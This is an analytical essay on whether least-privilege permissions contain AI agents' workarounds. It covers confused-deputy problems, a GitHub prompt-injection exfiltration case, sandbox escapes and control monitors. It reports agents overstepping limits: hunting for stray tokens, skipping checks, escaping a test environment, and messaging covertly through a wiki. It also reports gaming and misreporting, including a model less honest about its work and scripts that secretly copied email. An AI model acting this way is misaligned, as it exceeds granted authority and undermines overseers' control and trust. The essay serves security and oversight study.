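# Can least-privilege permissions make AI agents' workarounds harmless?

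## What least privilege is, and what a workaround is

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a code-hosting service, to carry out a task that a person describes in ordinary language. The model picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next one, until it finishes or gives up. Sometimes it meets an obstacle, such as a failed login, a server that refuses a request or a safety check that rejects a change. A workaround is a step that gets the agent past such an obstacle in a way its user or operator did not intend. For instance, agents have used an access token that someone had left within reach.

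People disagree about how much an AI agent's workarounds matter. One view, associated with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view of AI as a "normal technology", is that they matter little if the agent has only the permissions its task needs. Others reply that what a model tends to do when something blocks it still matters. Security engineers add that permissions help only if someone fits them to each task. All of them rely on the principle of least privilege, which is about fifty years old.

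### The principle and its terms

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), listed least privilege among eight design principles for computers that many people share. They wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or an error, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone investigates the misuse of a privilege. They did not claim that it stops a program from doing damage with the privileges it keeps. They paired least privilege with complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. Narrow permissions give little protection if a program can reach an object without that check.

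In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) restate least privilege for agents and stress that an agent given an extra right for one action should lose it as soon as the action is over. In their design, each task gets a new agent, which lasts only until the task ends.

Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. A phone app is a fixed program, so anyone can compare its code with the permissions it requests. An agent has no fixed program, so nobody can determine the least set of privileges it needs until the user types a request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one issue in a code tracker and then to summarize the same issue. The comment needs write access to a single text box, while the summary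 needs no write access.

For example, a coding assistant on GitHub, the site where programmers store and review code, reaches GitHub through a tool server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how agents find and call tools. According to Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, if the user logs the assistant in with a broad, old-style token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository (project folder) that the user can reach. If the user asks for a summary of the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools on that repository, and the rest of its access is excess permission.

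Four terms keep the parts of this example apart.

| Term | Meaning | In the GitHub example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | An allowed operation on a particular resource | Reading the issues of one repository |
| Credential | A token, key or password that lets its holder use certain permissions | The user's access token |
| Scope | The set of operations and resources that a credential covers | Reading and writing in every repository the user can reach |
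| Effective authority | Everything the agent can in fact cause to happen, whether or not anyone meant to permit it | All of the above, plus whatever other tokens and tools on the same machine make possible |

A tool is different from a permission. According to GitHub (2026), its server reads the scopes of an old-style token and hides the tools that the token does not cover. This shortens the list of tools the model can choose from, but the requests GitHub will accept still depend on the token.

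Effective authority is the hardest of the four to measure, and much of the later argument depends on it. A system that issues credentials can count only those it has issued. Parkinson and colleagues name several things that widen the gap between that count and what an agent can do, including credentials stored in tools and tokens kept by tool servers. An assistant may therefore be able to do more than the two permissions its administrator granted would allow.

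### What the common restrictions stop

The most direct restriction is a credential with a narrow scope. GitHub advises users of its server to grant only the scopes they need and to keep separate tokens for separate projects. If the assistant's token allows only reading one repository, GitHub itself refuses every other request made with that token, whatever the model has read or concluded. But the narrow token does not limit the use of a broader one stored elsewhere on the user's machine.

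Read-only access stops the agent from changing or deleting things, but it doesn't stop disclosure, because the agent can still read private files. The protection also depends on where the restriction is applied. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode, and Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode*, a developer's walk through the code, shows that the server applies it by filtering out the tools that write. This protection depends on the server's code being correct, and the token the server uses may still be able to write. GitHub's setup instructions have the user keep that token in a settings file. An agent that has a command line and can read the file could send its own requests to GitHub, bypassing the server's filter. A read-only token would prevent those requests from writing as well.

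A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. It can protect the user's other files, and any keys stored among them, from whatever the agent does inside. In the strictest form, which Saltzer and Schroeder called complete isolation, no information flows in or out, and few useful tasks can be done that way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), an engineering account of the company's coding agent, says that sandboxes are safe but laborious, since each new capability has to be configured, and that anything that requires the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. The GitHub assistant has to reach GitHub, so someone must give it access from inside the sandbox, and it can then do anything there that its token allows.

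All three restrictions work outside the model, which is much of their appeal to engineers. A server that rejects a token, for example, does so every time. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast these restrictions with training a model never to do something, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee that depends on the input.

### Authority misused from within

A program can also do damage with authority that it properly holds. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the classic case, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because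 the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and had no way to mark which one it was using for each request. The compiler's licence covered a whole directory when it needed only one file. Narrowing the licence would have saved the billing records but left the fault in place, because a user could still have named the statistics file and destroyed it, a point Hardy leaves to the reader in a parenthesis. He proposed replacing names with capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify a file and authorize the holder to use it. The user would hand over a ticket for the output file and the compiler would use its own ticket for the statistics, so the two could not get mixed up.

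Language model assistants have a worse version of the compiler's problem, since they hold their user's access token while reading text written by strangers. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that a model receives everything as one run of text and cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions inside a web page or an email. Planting instructions there is called prompt injection, and it makes the agent a confused deputy for the attacker.

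Willison's trifecta is the three things that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent that lacks any one of them is much harder to use for theft. The attacker has nothing to steal if the agent can't access private data, and no way to give it instructions if it never reads untrusted content. Stopping the agent from sending information out is harder than it sounds, because a request for a web page or an image can carry data in its URL.

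*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, demonstrates all three on GitHub. The researchers filed a malicious issue in a public repository, as anyone can, then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at that repository's open issues. The agent read the planted text, fetched data from the owner's private repositories and published it in a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could read. The published data included the owner's salary and plans to move to South America. Nobody had tampered with the tools, and Invariant Labs found no flaw in the MCP server's code. Permissions to read issues, read private code and open pull requests are ordinary for a programmer's assistant.

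Least privilege would have prevented this attack. As Parkinson and colleagues point out, a token limited to reading the one repository would have been enough. GitHub (2025) has since offered a different fix, a "lockdown" setting that removes much of the untrusted content by withholding text written by people who lack the right to change the public repository. But some legitimate tasks need the whole combination, such as Parkinson and colleagues' example of moving private code into a public repository. If the agent has also read untrusted text, the smallest set of permissions that lets it finish this task is the dangerous one. Taking permissions back midway does not help much, because whatever the agent has already read stays in its working text. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose barring the combination for an entire session, even when the agent no longer holds the permissions that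 made it up, and leaving exceptions to the owner.

### What counts as a workaround

An outsider supplied the aim in the GitHub attack, but many workarounds involve no outsider. Anthropic's engineering account describes an agent that hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking anyone, began searching configuration files and environment variables for other tokens. This is task-level instrumental behavior, meaning that the agent seeks access, information or resources because they help it finish the assigned task. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a long-term goal.

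Other causes can produce the same command. An agent may make a mistake, such as deleting a shared database that it took for a test copy. It may be obeying a malicious instruction, as on GitHub. Or it may be pursuing a goal of its own that outlasts the task, which is what people usually mean by a misaligned model. Anthropic separates the same causes, and uses "overeager behavior" for an agent that tries to help but goes beyond what its user would approve. In March 2026 the company reported that it had cases of overeager behavior and honest mistakes from its own testing, but did not then see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. This is a developer's report on its own product, and it gives examples rather than rates. The categories also overlap in places. The company counts as overeager an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches (separate lines of work in a repository),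 which could equally be called a mistake.

A permission system handles a single request the same way whatever caused it. If the token does not cover deletion, the deletion fails. The cause matters more after the refusal, because an agent that needs access to finish its task has a reason to look for another way in, while an agent that confused two databases has no particular reason to.

Suppose the user has given the GitHub assistant a token that can only read one repository, and now asks it to fix a failing build. The assistant finds the bug and tries to save the corrected code to the repository, but GitHub rejects the change. It can stop and report what it found, ask the user for write access, or try another route. Writing the correction into a file for the user to apply is a perfectly good route, but searching the machine for a token that can write is a workaround. Both finish the job.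 They differ in whether the user would have agreed to them, which the token's permissions don't show.

Anthropic tries to supply the missing part by instructing the agent. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews risky actions. When it blocks one, it tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer path and not to route around the block. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent then usually finds a safer way or asks, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decisions go back to the person. The experiments on permission boundaries examine how often agents ignore a refusal.

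Some workarounds need no extra access. In another of Anthropic's cases, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. The option was part of a command the agent could already run.

### Two meanings of "harmless"

The found token and the skipped check show that "least privilege makes workarounds harmless" can mean two different things. The first claim, about enforcement, is that the agent cannot exceed its permissions. This holds if every route to a resource goes through a check and no stray credential widens the agent's effective authority, and engineers can test it without knowing how the model tends to behave. The second claim is that the agent cannot do harm within its permissions. This depends on what the permissions allow and, if they allow anything dangerous, on what the agent does with them.

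Parkinson and colleagues propose limiting how much extra authority an agent can hold and for how long. They state that this limit bounds exposure but not harm, because a disclosure can happen in seconds. They argue that authority should be forbidden outright or need approval at each use if nobody can undo its misuse.

For the issue summary, the two claims are nearly the same, because an assistant that can only read one public repository can do little harm beyond writing a bad or misleading summary. But repairing the build requires write access to the code, which lets the assistant either fix the bug or delete the failing test. Both changes make the build pass, and GitHub's permissions allow both.

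## The case that permissions are enough

Someone who thinks permissions are enough can argue like this:

1. An agent can do harm only if it has the authority to carry out the harmful operation.
2. The people who deploy an agent decide how much authority it gets.
3. So they can limit the harm it does by limiting its authority, whatever the agent is disposed to do.

The argument's main strength is that it doesn't depend on a model's dispositions, meaning what the model tends to do in a particular kind of situation. One example is whether it stops to ask or tries another route when a login fails. If the GitHub assistant can only read one public repository, the worst it can do is give the user a false summary, whether it is careful, careless or following a stranger's planted instructions.

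An agent's dispositions affect which outcome it brings about, but the harm can't exceed that of the worst outcome it is able to cause. Making an outcome impossible for the agent can lower this limit but can't raise it. This argument covers only the worst case. The harm that actually happens could still go up, because an agent that loses a safe route may take a worse one that is still open.

"Authority" also has to mean the same thing in both premises. An agent needs effective authority to do harm, while deployers decide which permissions to grant. If the agent can do much more than they granted, each premise is true in a different sense of the word, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

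Even then, the argument doesn't show that workarounds are harmless, because permissions can limit harm and still allow a lot of it. To conclude that workarounds do no serious harm, we also have to assume that the permissions a task needs don't allow serious harm. That assumption is false for tasks such as moving private code into a public repository.

### What an administrator can check in advance

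Much of the argument's appeal is practical. An administrator can read a token's scope before the agent starts work, but nobody can read a model's dispositions that directly. Testers can measure how often the model does something unwanted in many situations, but the agent will later meet situations they didn't try. Even one bad choice in a thousand may be too many for an agent that makes thousands of choices a day.

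Companies also often have more control over their permissions than over their models. A company that rents a model from a developer usually can't retrain it, and the developer may replace it with a new version. But the company issues its own tokens, and a token limited to one repository has the same limit whichever model uses it.

But a check before use can go out of date. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, says in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) that a long-running task can create new risks as the agent gains capabilities, and that each change should prompt a new review of which tools it may use. Alabi was criticizing how OpenAI had assessed its model's intent at the start of a test, but the same problem applies to a list of permissions. If an agent finds a password during its task, the list the administrator read beforehand no longer describes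 what it can do.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that people can keep AI under control by the means they use for other technologies, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps by which people might lose control of AI. Systems become more capable and so gain power, meaning the ability to change their environment, and that power leads to a loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They write that people who worry about superintelligence doubt anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, and so try to align the systems, that is, make them act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the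 systems from gaining that power, which is the part of their essay closest to the argument about authority.

They give least privilege three sentences in their discussion of control, describing it as a cybersecurity principle and saying that engineers can design similar protections for AI in consequential settings. They also list many other borrowed methods, including audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and mathematical proofs that critical code meets its specification. They add some ideas from AI safety research, such as using language models to judge proposed actions. They see only a limited role for alignment and for having humans approve every action. They expect such approval either to become a formality or to be outcompeted by less safe systems.

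Their list also includes designing systems so that people can reverse any action that changes something. This reduces the harm from operations that the task needs, which least privilege leaves in place. If the GitHub assistant deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug, a programmer who notices can restore the test from the repository's history. Reversibility doesn't help when the harm is a disclosure, because nobody can make a reader forget the information.

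On misalignment, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "the primary defense" lies downstream of the model, in the systems and institutions that its actions have to pass through. These are the same defenses that protect against human attackers, such as hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity. They support this with an example about misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or for phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords), because that depends on what the person does with it. Email filters and browser warnings can catch the phishing without any information about the model. The idea is older than the essay and appears in the title of their March 2024 piece, *AI safety is not a model property*.

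They also point out that relying on the model's judgment can conflict with least privilege. To judge a user's intentions well, the model would need extensive information about that user, and giving it this access would create new opportunities for theft. An agent that finds a token on its user's machine may similarly not know why the token is there, but it can ask, which is often impossible for a model that sees only an attacker's request.

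### Minor uses first, and the "natural check"

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in their 2025 essay that an AI system would have to perform reliably in less critical uses long before anyone let it make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owner will shut it down and redesign it. They conclude that a system that takes commands too literally would never be put in charge of anything important.

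This argument relies on evidence about dispositions, because the robot earns more authority by behaving well when it has less. Someone who says that permissions are enough "whatever the agent is disposed to do" leaves out this part of Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

Minor tasks are an imperfect test of how an agent will handle major ones. An agent might behave well only while the stakes are low or people are watching. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and think developers have advantages in detecting it, including the ability to examine the model's internals. The test can also fail without deception. An assistant that has spent a year summarizing issues has never had GitHub reject a code change, so its owner can learn little from its good record about how it will respond to a rejection. The minor tasks have to contain the same kinds of obstacle as the major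 ones.

The other argument is about automating large tasks from end to end. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their working time specifying what AI systems should do and overseeing them. Companies will always be tempted to remove these people and let the systems complete larger tasks alone. Removing them makes the work harder to follow and control, which raises the risk of accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this risk to act as "a natural check against ceding too much control". They think market forces will be the main restraint, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using, and that regulation should help.

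The check depends on how much of the harm falls on the company. If an agent damages its own company's database, the company has a good reason to narrow the agent's permissions. If it damages somebody else's, the company has less reason to do so, unless the law makes it pay for the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about races between companies. They say these races have often led to poor safety because the companies could leave others to bear the harm, until regulators intervened. A successful workaround is also easy to miss. If an agent uses a token it shouldn't have touched and nothing breaks, its user sees a finished task and may well give it a bigger one.

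### How much further "harmless" goes

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doesn't support the claim that least privilege makes workarounds harmless. They propose many layers of control and never suggest that permissions could replace the rest. Their argument about misalignment is also mainly about catastrophes, and a workaround can do lesser harm, such as publishing the user's salary.

They write that control is much more tractable if AI systems don't become meaningfully more capable than people working with AI assistance. They believe this condition will hold, but acknowledge that they can't be certain of their predictions. They don't claim that permissions will contain an agent however capable it becomes.

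The claim that permissions make workarounds harmless is probably strongest if "harmless" means that an agent can't do anything worse than what the company accepted when it granted the permissions. This is a sensible standard for a business. Companies already give permissions to employees whose minds they can't read. When a company lets a new programmer change its code, it accepts that the programmer may break something, and it has reviews and backups for that reason. But the company has to know what it accepted, and employees are also restrained by consequences, such as the risk of being fired for searching a colleague's files for passwords. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, said in TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident* that an agent is more like a brilliant intern with "no instinct for boundaries" and whatever credentials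 the company handed over.

### How security practitioners saw the 2026 incidents

Lee was commenting on the best-known incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Lee concluded that "guardrails are etiquette, and access control is law". Many other practitioners also blamed the people who built the environment.

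Critics mainly complained that the environment had any connection to the outside. OpenAI had let the agents install software through an internal server, and they got out through a flaw in it. Martin Boone, a security researcher, called this human error and said he would expect an isolated environment to have no physical link to the internet (Origo, *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását*, 2026, a Hungarian account of interviews by TechCrunch). Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, told TechTarget that it was "a sandbox with a hole" and that nobody seemed to have been monitoring the system. Horatau (2026) argues more generally in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that engineers have known for decades that sandboxes fail, so they build further defenses for when that happens. He thinks OpenAI didn't, and that much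 of what it presented as evidence of its models' capabilities resulted from both the models and a badly designed environment.

Practitioners also doubted that the agents had done anything new. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* cites researchers who studied Hugging Face's timeline of the attack and found old techniques that any capable team of human testers would use. If they are right, defenders already knew how to stop each step.

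These critics had the benefit of hindsight, as Origo acknowledges, and several of them sell security advice. But their central claim is hard to dispute. Agents with no network connection could not have reached Hugging Face over the internet, whatever they were trying to do. OpenAI decided what to connect and could have prevented the attack by choosing differently.

It's less clear that someone checking the agents' permissions would have seen the danger. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, pointed out in *What went wrong*, Gold's (2026) report for CNN, that neither OpenAI nor the maker of the software had known about the flaw. As written, the agents' permissions let them install packages and do little else. A reviewer would have had to ask what else the agents could do if the server failed, which is a question about effective authority.

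The remedies also suit tests better than ordinary work. A security practitioner named Keirstead told The Stack that the agents should have had to request software from people or other agents outside the environment, and that the software would then go in a read-only location. Ji suggested flying engineers to the data center to plug into the network there. A company can put up with these measures for a dangerous test. But users of the GitHub assistant can't protect themselves by cutting it off from GitHub, because it can't do anything useful without that connection. The incident is therefore good evidence that strict isolation works for tasks that can be done inside it, but weaker evidence about agents whose tasks take them outside.

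Some people in security don't think outside restrictions are enough. Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, told Gold that AI models consider the consequences of their actions only if developers train them to. Even those who blame the environment tend to ask for more than narrow permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance advised companies to cut unnecessary permissions immediately, but also to monitor agents, make sure that systems can recover quickly, and put someone in charge of responding when an agent misbehaves. OpenAI said in August 2026 that preventing such incidents would take sustained investment in alignment and control as well as security. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the incident as a sign of powerful models rather than poor engineering, but several of its critics want similar remedies.

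### What Kapoor and Narayanan changed in 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan responded to the incidents in September 2026 with an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish alignment, which changes the model, from AI control, which works from outside the model. Least privilege is one form of control.

They agree with the practitioners about what went wrong. They say OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and that the incidents are "primarily a security story". But they disagree with practitioners who think companies only need to apply thirty-year-old methods to a new kind of software. They write that securing agents "is not a solved problem". They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with more capable agents, but say it will do so only if companies invest enough in it.

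They also say that additional money would probably do more good in control than in alignment, which doesn't imply that alignment is unimportant. In their account, the AI community has given alignment by far the most attention and investment, while companies have left known control techniques unused. Neglected work plausibly offers the cheapest improvements, and the Hugging Face incident is a good example of a company not taking an available precaution. But we can't infer from one such failure how much control can achieve once companies have taken the obvious precautions. If agents then keep finding new ways around them, additional money might do more good in alignment.

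More research alone wouldn't have helped a company that didn't use existing methods. So Kapoor and Narayanan also call for usable tools built from known techniques, and for organizational changes that get companies to adopt them. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, which would strengthen the natural check by making a company pay when its agent harms someone else.

More important for the argument about permissions, Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the essay that they were too confident that companies would take basic control precautions. In 2025 they had expected market forces to provide much of the pressure to do so. OpenAI presumably had more expertise and more reason to be careful than most companies that use agents, and its precautions were still inadequate. This doesn't show that permissions fail when people apply them well, but permissions depend on people applying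 them, so any assessment of them as a defense has to include the cases in which people don't.

They also admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, as opposed to widespread deployment. This weakens their earlier argument that people would learn about a system's faults through minor uses before giving it anything important to do, because even a test can do damage if the system can reach the outside world. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test. So people have to set an agent's limits before they know how it behaves, and strict limits can hide the behavior the test is meant to reveal.

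Kapoor and Narayanan's third admission is that they underplayed how unevenly AI capabilities develop, and so underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. This matters here because an agent that is good at finding flaws in software can look for flaws in whatever enforces its permissions.

They maintain that much of their original view has held up. They had expected dangerous behavior to become visible before it could do great damage, and they say the incidents fit this because the agents were bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. The public still reacted fiercely. But visibility only helps if someone acts on it, and the public doesn't always hear quickly. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) describes another incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old wiki to exchange messages, and reports that OpenAI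 seems to have known about it for months without disclosing it.

### Where the argument is most exposed

As tasks grow broader, the hardest assumption to defend is that the permissions a task needs don't allow serious harm. An assistant that handles a whole software release, for instance, may need to deploy new code to customers. Even with no excess permissions, it could cause an outage. Limiting its permissions would still limit the harm, but not enough to make its workarounds harmless.

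Deployers can give an agent narrow permissions, but the argument depends on them actually doing so, and continuing to when a refused request holds up their work. If people routinely hand over a broad token to save time, the protection may be absent even if the theory is right. Kapoor and Narayanan's admission about companies is some evidence of this, although it concerns a developer's tests rather than everyday use.

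Granted permissions become less reliable as a measure of effective authority as agents get better at finding other routes. A stray token or a server flaw adds nothing to what an agent can do if the agent would never manage to find it. A more capable agent might find it, and would then have more effective authority with the same permissions on the same machine. Better engineering can close some of these routes. For the rest, the outcome depends on whether the agent looks for them, which the argument from permissions deliberately leaves out.

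## The case that the agent's dispositions still matter

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but the agent still chooses among the actions they allow, and it may or may not look for a way around them. People who think dispositions matter start from these two facts. Few of them want to do without permissions.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued against a version of this view that was mostly about future systems. It held that a superintelligent system could behave well until it had gained enough power, and could defeat any attempt to find out whether it was really aligned. The incidents of 2026 moved the argument to agents that already exist. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that the AI safety community has seen these incidents largely as a crisis for alignment.

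Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that tests AI models, was one of three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. In Sabin's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praises outside controls as an extra layer in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), but he doesn't accept monitoring as a lasting answer if models will get around their restrictions to finish a task. A former employee who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years argues in a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next, that even developers don't understand "what boundaries their models will obey". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) likewise states that the attack showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone.

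The arguments below don't require an agent to have long-term goals. They require only that it take instrumental steps to complete a task, such as searching for a token so it can fix a build. That behavior is a problem whether or not the agent has any other goal. The Indian Express notes that there is little evidence of long-term goals so far. It also cites Eryk Salvaggio, a Cambridge researcher, who warns that words like "scheming" and "rogue" can bring in assumptions about intention that the agents' behavior doesn't establish.

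### Useful authority can also do damage

People usually give an agent a task because they want something changed, so the agent needs permission to change it. For many tasks, the same operation does damage if the agent applies it to the wrong thing or at the wrong time. In those cases, the permissions needed for the task also allow the damage, and whether it happens depends on what the agent does.

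In The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine*, Karthik Vaidhyanathan, a software engineering researcher in Hyderabad, gives the example of an agent that is told to cut a company's computing costs and shuts down systems the company needs. Vaidhyanathan concludes that companies should restrict what agents can access, change or execute. That would help, but turning off unused machines is an obvious way to save money, so an agent that can't turn anything off will be worse at the job. An agent with permission to turn machines off has to distinguish an idle server from one that runs the payroll once a month. The company can forbid it to touch the payroll server, but only if someone remembers to include that server in the restrictions.

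The company could instead let the agent recommend shutdowns and have an employee carry them out. Ramarao Kanneganti, the technology chief of Aganitha AI, tells the same newspaper that the crucial distinction is between giving an agent information and giving it authority. This arrangement works well for a dozen servers. With thousands, the employee either does much of the work the company wanted to automate or stops checking the recommendations closely.

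### A permission check doesn't know the purpose

An ordinary permission check allows or refuses an agent's request based on the credential, the operation, the resource and perhaps a few other facts, such as the time. If two requests match on all of these, the check has to give both the same answer.

Suppose the GitHub assistant has write access and asks to delete a test file. Its user may have told it to remove the tests for a feature that the company has dropped. Or the test may be failing because of a real bug, and deleting it is the quickest way to make the build pass. The token, the operation and the file are identical in both cases, so an administrator can only allow both deletions or forbid both, and better code in the permission system won't change that.

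A check can also stop an action that would have helped. The Indian Express' *AI's real danger is not the future* recounts a report by Udaya Kumar P L, who runs a project to record historical inscriptions in Bengaluru. A coding agent's faulty command was deleting the project's files, and a safety system twice blocked the agent from stopping it.

The natural reply is to give the check more information, as OpenAI has done with its monitors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that read the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. These examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. A monitor like this could notice that the assistant deleted the test right after failing to fix the bug.

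But a monitor that judges purposes lacks some of the advantages of permissions. It makes mistakes, as any model does, and it depends on the evidence it gets. OpenAI points out that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat. OpenAI's monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Monitoring can be slow, too. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system surfaces concerning activity, while a deletion or a disclosure can take seconds. A monitor can block actions before they happen, as the second model in Claude Code's auto mode does, but then each of its mistakes either lets a bad action through or holds up a good one.

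### Some agents test a boundary harder than others

People write the network rules, issue the tokens and set up the servers that limit what an agent can do, and they make mistakes. A mistake may do no harm for years because nobody happens to use it. An agent that responds to a refusal by trying every other route is much more likely to find such a mistake than one that stops.

An agent that tries more routes past a boundary is more likely to find one left open by mistake. Suppose that each route has a probability *p* of being open, independently of the others. An agent that tries *n* routes then finds at least one open with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, an agent that tries one route succeeds 1% of the time, and an agent that tries a hundred routes past the same boundary succeeds about 63% of the time. Real routes aren't independent, since a careless administrator tends to leave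 several open and a careful one may leave none, so the exact figure means little. But *n* depends heavily on the agent's disposition, and engineers who work only on the boundary can't change *n* directly.

They can lower *p* by finding and closing gaps. Cotra worries that more capable agents will raise it again by exploiting flaws that weaker agents couldn't. She told Sabin that companies can harden their sandboxes, but agents will be much more capable in six months. If they have the same motivations as the agents in the July attack, she said, they will "try their hardest to find holes in your security". Agents can also share what they find, as the agents in that attack did, so hundreds can use a gap that one discovers.

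This is a forecast, and the July attack is limited evidence for it. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that known methods would have prevented the attack, it tested persistent agents only against a weak boundary and leaves open how they would do against a strong one. The Indian Express similarly argues that evidence about current systems is starting to get mixed up with assumptions about future ones. It suggests that the case for slowing down AI development would be much stronger if agents began to defeat serious attempts to control them.

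Defenders can search for gaps too. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. When they succeed, engineers can fix the flaw before another agent uses it. This approach might well keep up with more capable agents, because defenders can use the same capabilities. But it relies on the models to search properly and report everything they find, so it also depends on their dispositions.

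### The missing-context argument cuts both ways

As described earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing emails to argue that a model often lacks the context to judge whether a request is harmful. In their 2025 essay, they add that no step in such an attack has to be malicious on its own. An attacker may have a model scan public profiles, pick targets and write messages, while the plan that connects these steps exists only in the attacker's code. They conclude that safeguards in the model will either block too many legitimate uses or fail against people who combine harmless-looking requests.

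This is a good argument about misuse. But a permission check usually has less context than the model, so if missing context is a reason not to rely on the model, it is also a reason not to rely on the check. When the GitHub assistant asks to delete a test, the permission system has the token and the file name. The assistant also has the user's instructions, the error message, the code and a record of what it has already tried.

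Workarounds also differ from misuse in whether the user is hiding information from the model. A phisher has a strong reason to hide an email's purpose, while the user of a coding assistant will usually answer if the assistant asks whether it may use a token it has found. Whether the assistant asks depends on its dispositions, and more context won't help if it goes ahead anyway.

Someone who favors permissions can reply that the check was never supposed to judge the request, because an administrator did the judging earlier, when choosing the scope. The administrator may have known things that the agent doesn't, such as which repositories contain customers' data, and a permission system can use that knowledge. But the administrator chose the scope before the user made the request, so the agent knows things about the task that the administrator couldn't.

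A permission check ignores most of the context, which can be an advantage because planted instructions can't influence it. An agent that takes more of its surroundings into account gives an attacker more ways to manipulate it.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they are "not against model alignment", and credit it with reducing harmful outputs and hindering casual attackers. Their argument about context shows that a model's judgment is a poor main defense against a determined attacker, but not that it is worthless when the agent's own user would gladly explain what the task is for.

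### How far anyone can rely on a disposition

The most serious difficulty for this side is that dispositions are unstable and hard to check. An agent that asks before using a found token in one setting may not ask in another. It may also behave differently when a user writes "get this working tonight, whatever it takes" than when a user writes "see if you can fix this". OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page lists a study of how agents' behavior differs between safety tests and real use, and how those differences relate to the models' interpretation of a test's purpose. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a safety test, its test results will make it look safer than it is.

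Training that improves one disposition may damage another. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an OpenAI agent that, after its context was reset, wrote but never ran scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. OpenAI suspected that the behavior came from training the model to resist prompt injection.

Dispositions can also get worse from one model to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its leading model. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the new model had regressed. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it would push ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.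 A company that had relaxed the older model's permissions after testing it would have had to test the new model before giving it the same permissions.

The same case shows that developers can measure some dispositions well enough to act on them. OpenAI found the regression before release and withheld the model. The tests could show that the newer model was worse than the older one without proving that the older one was safe.

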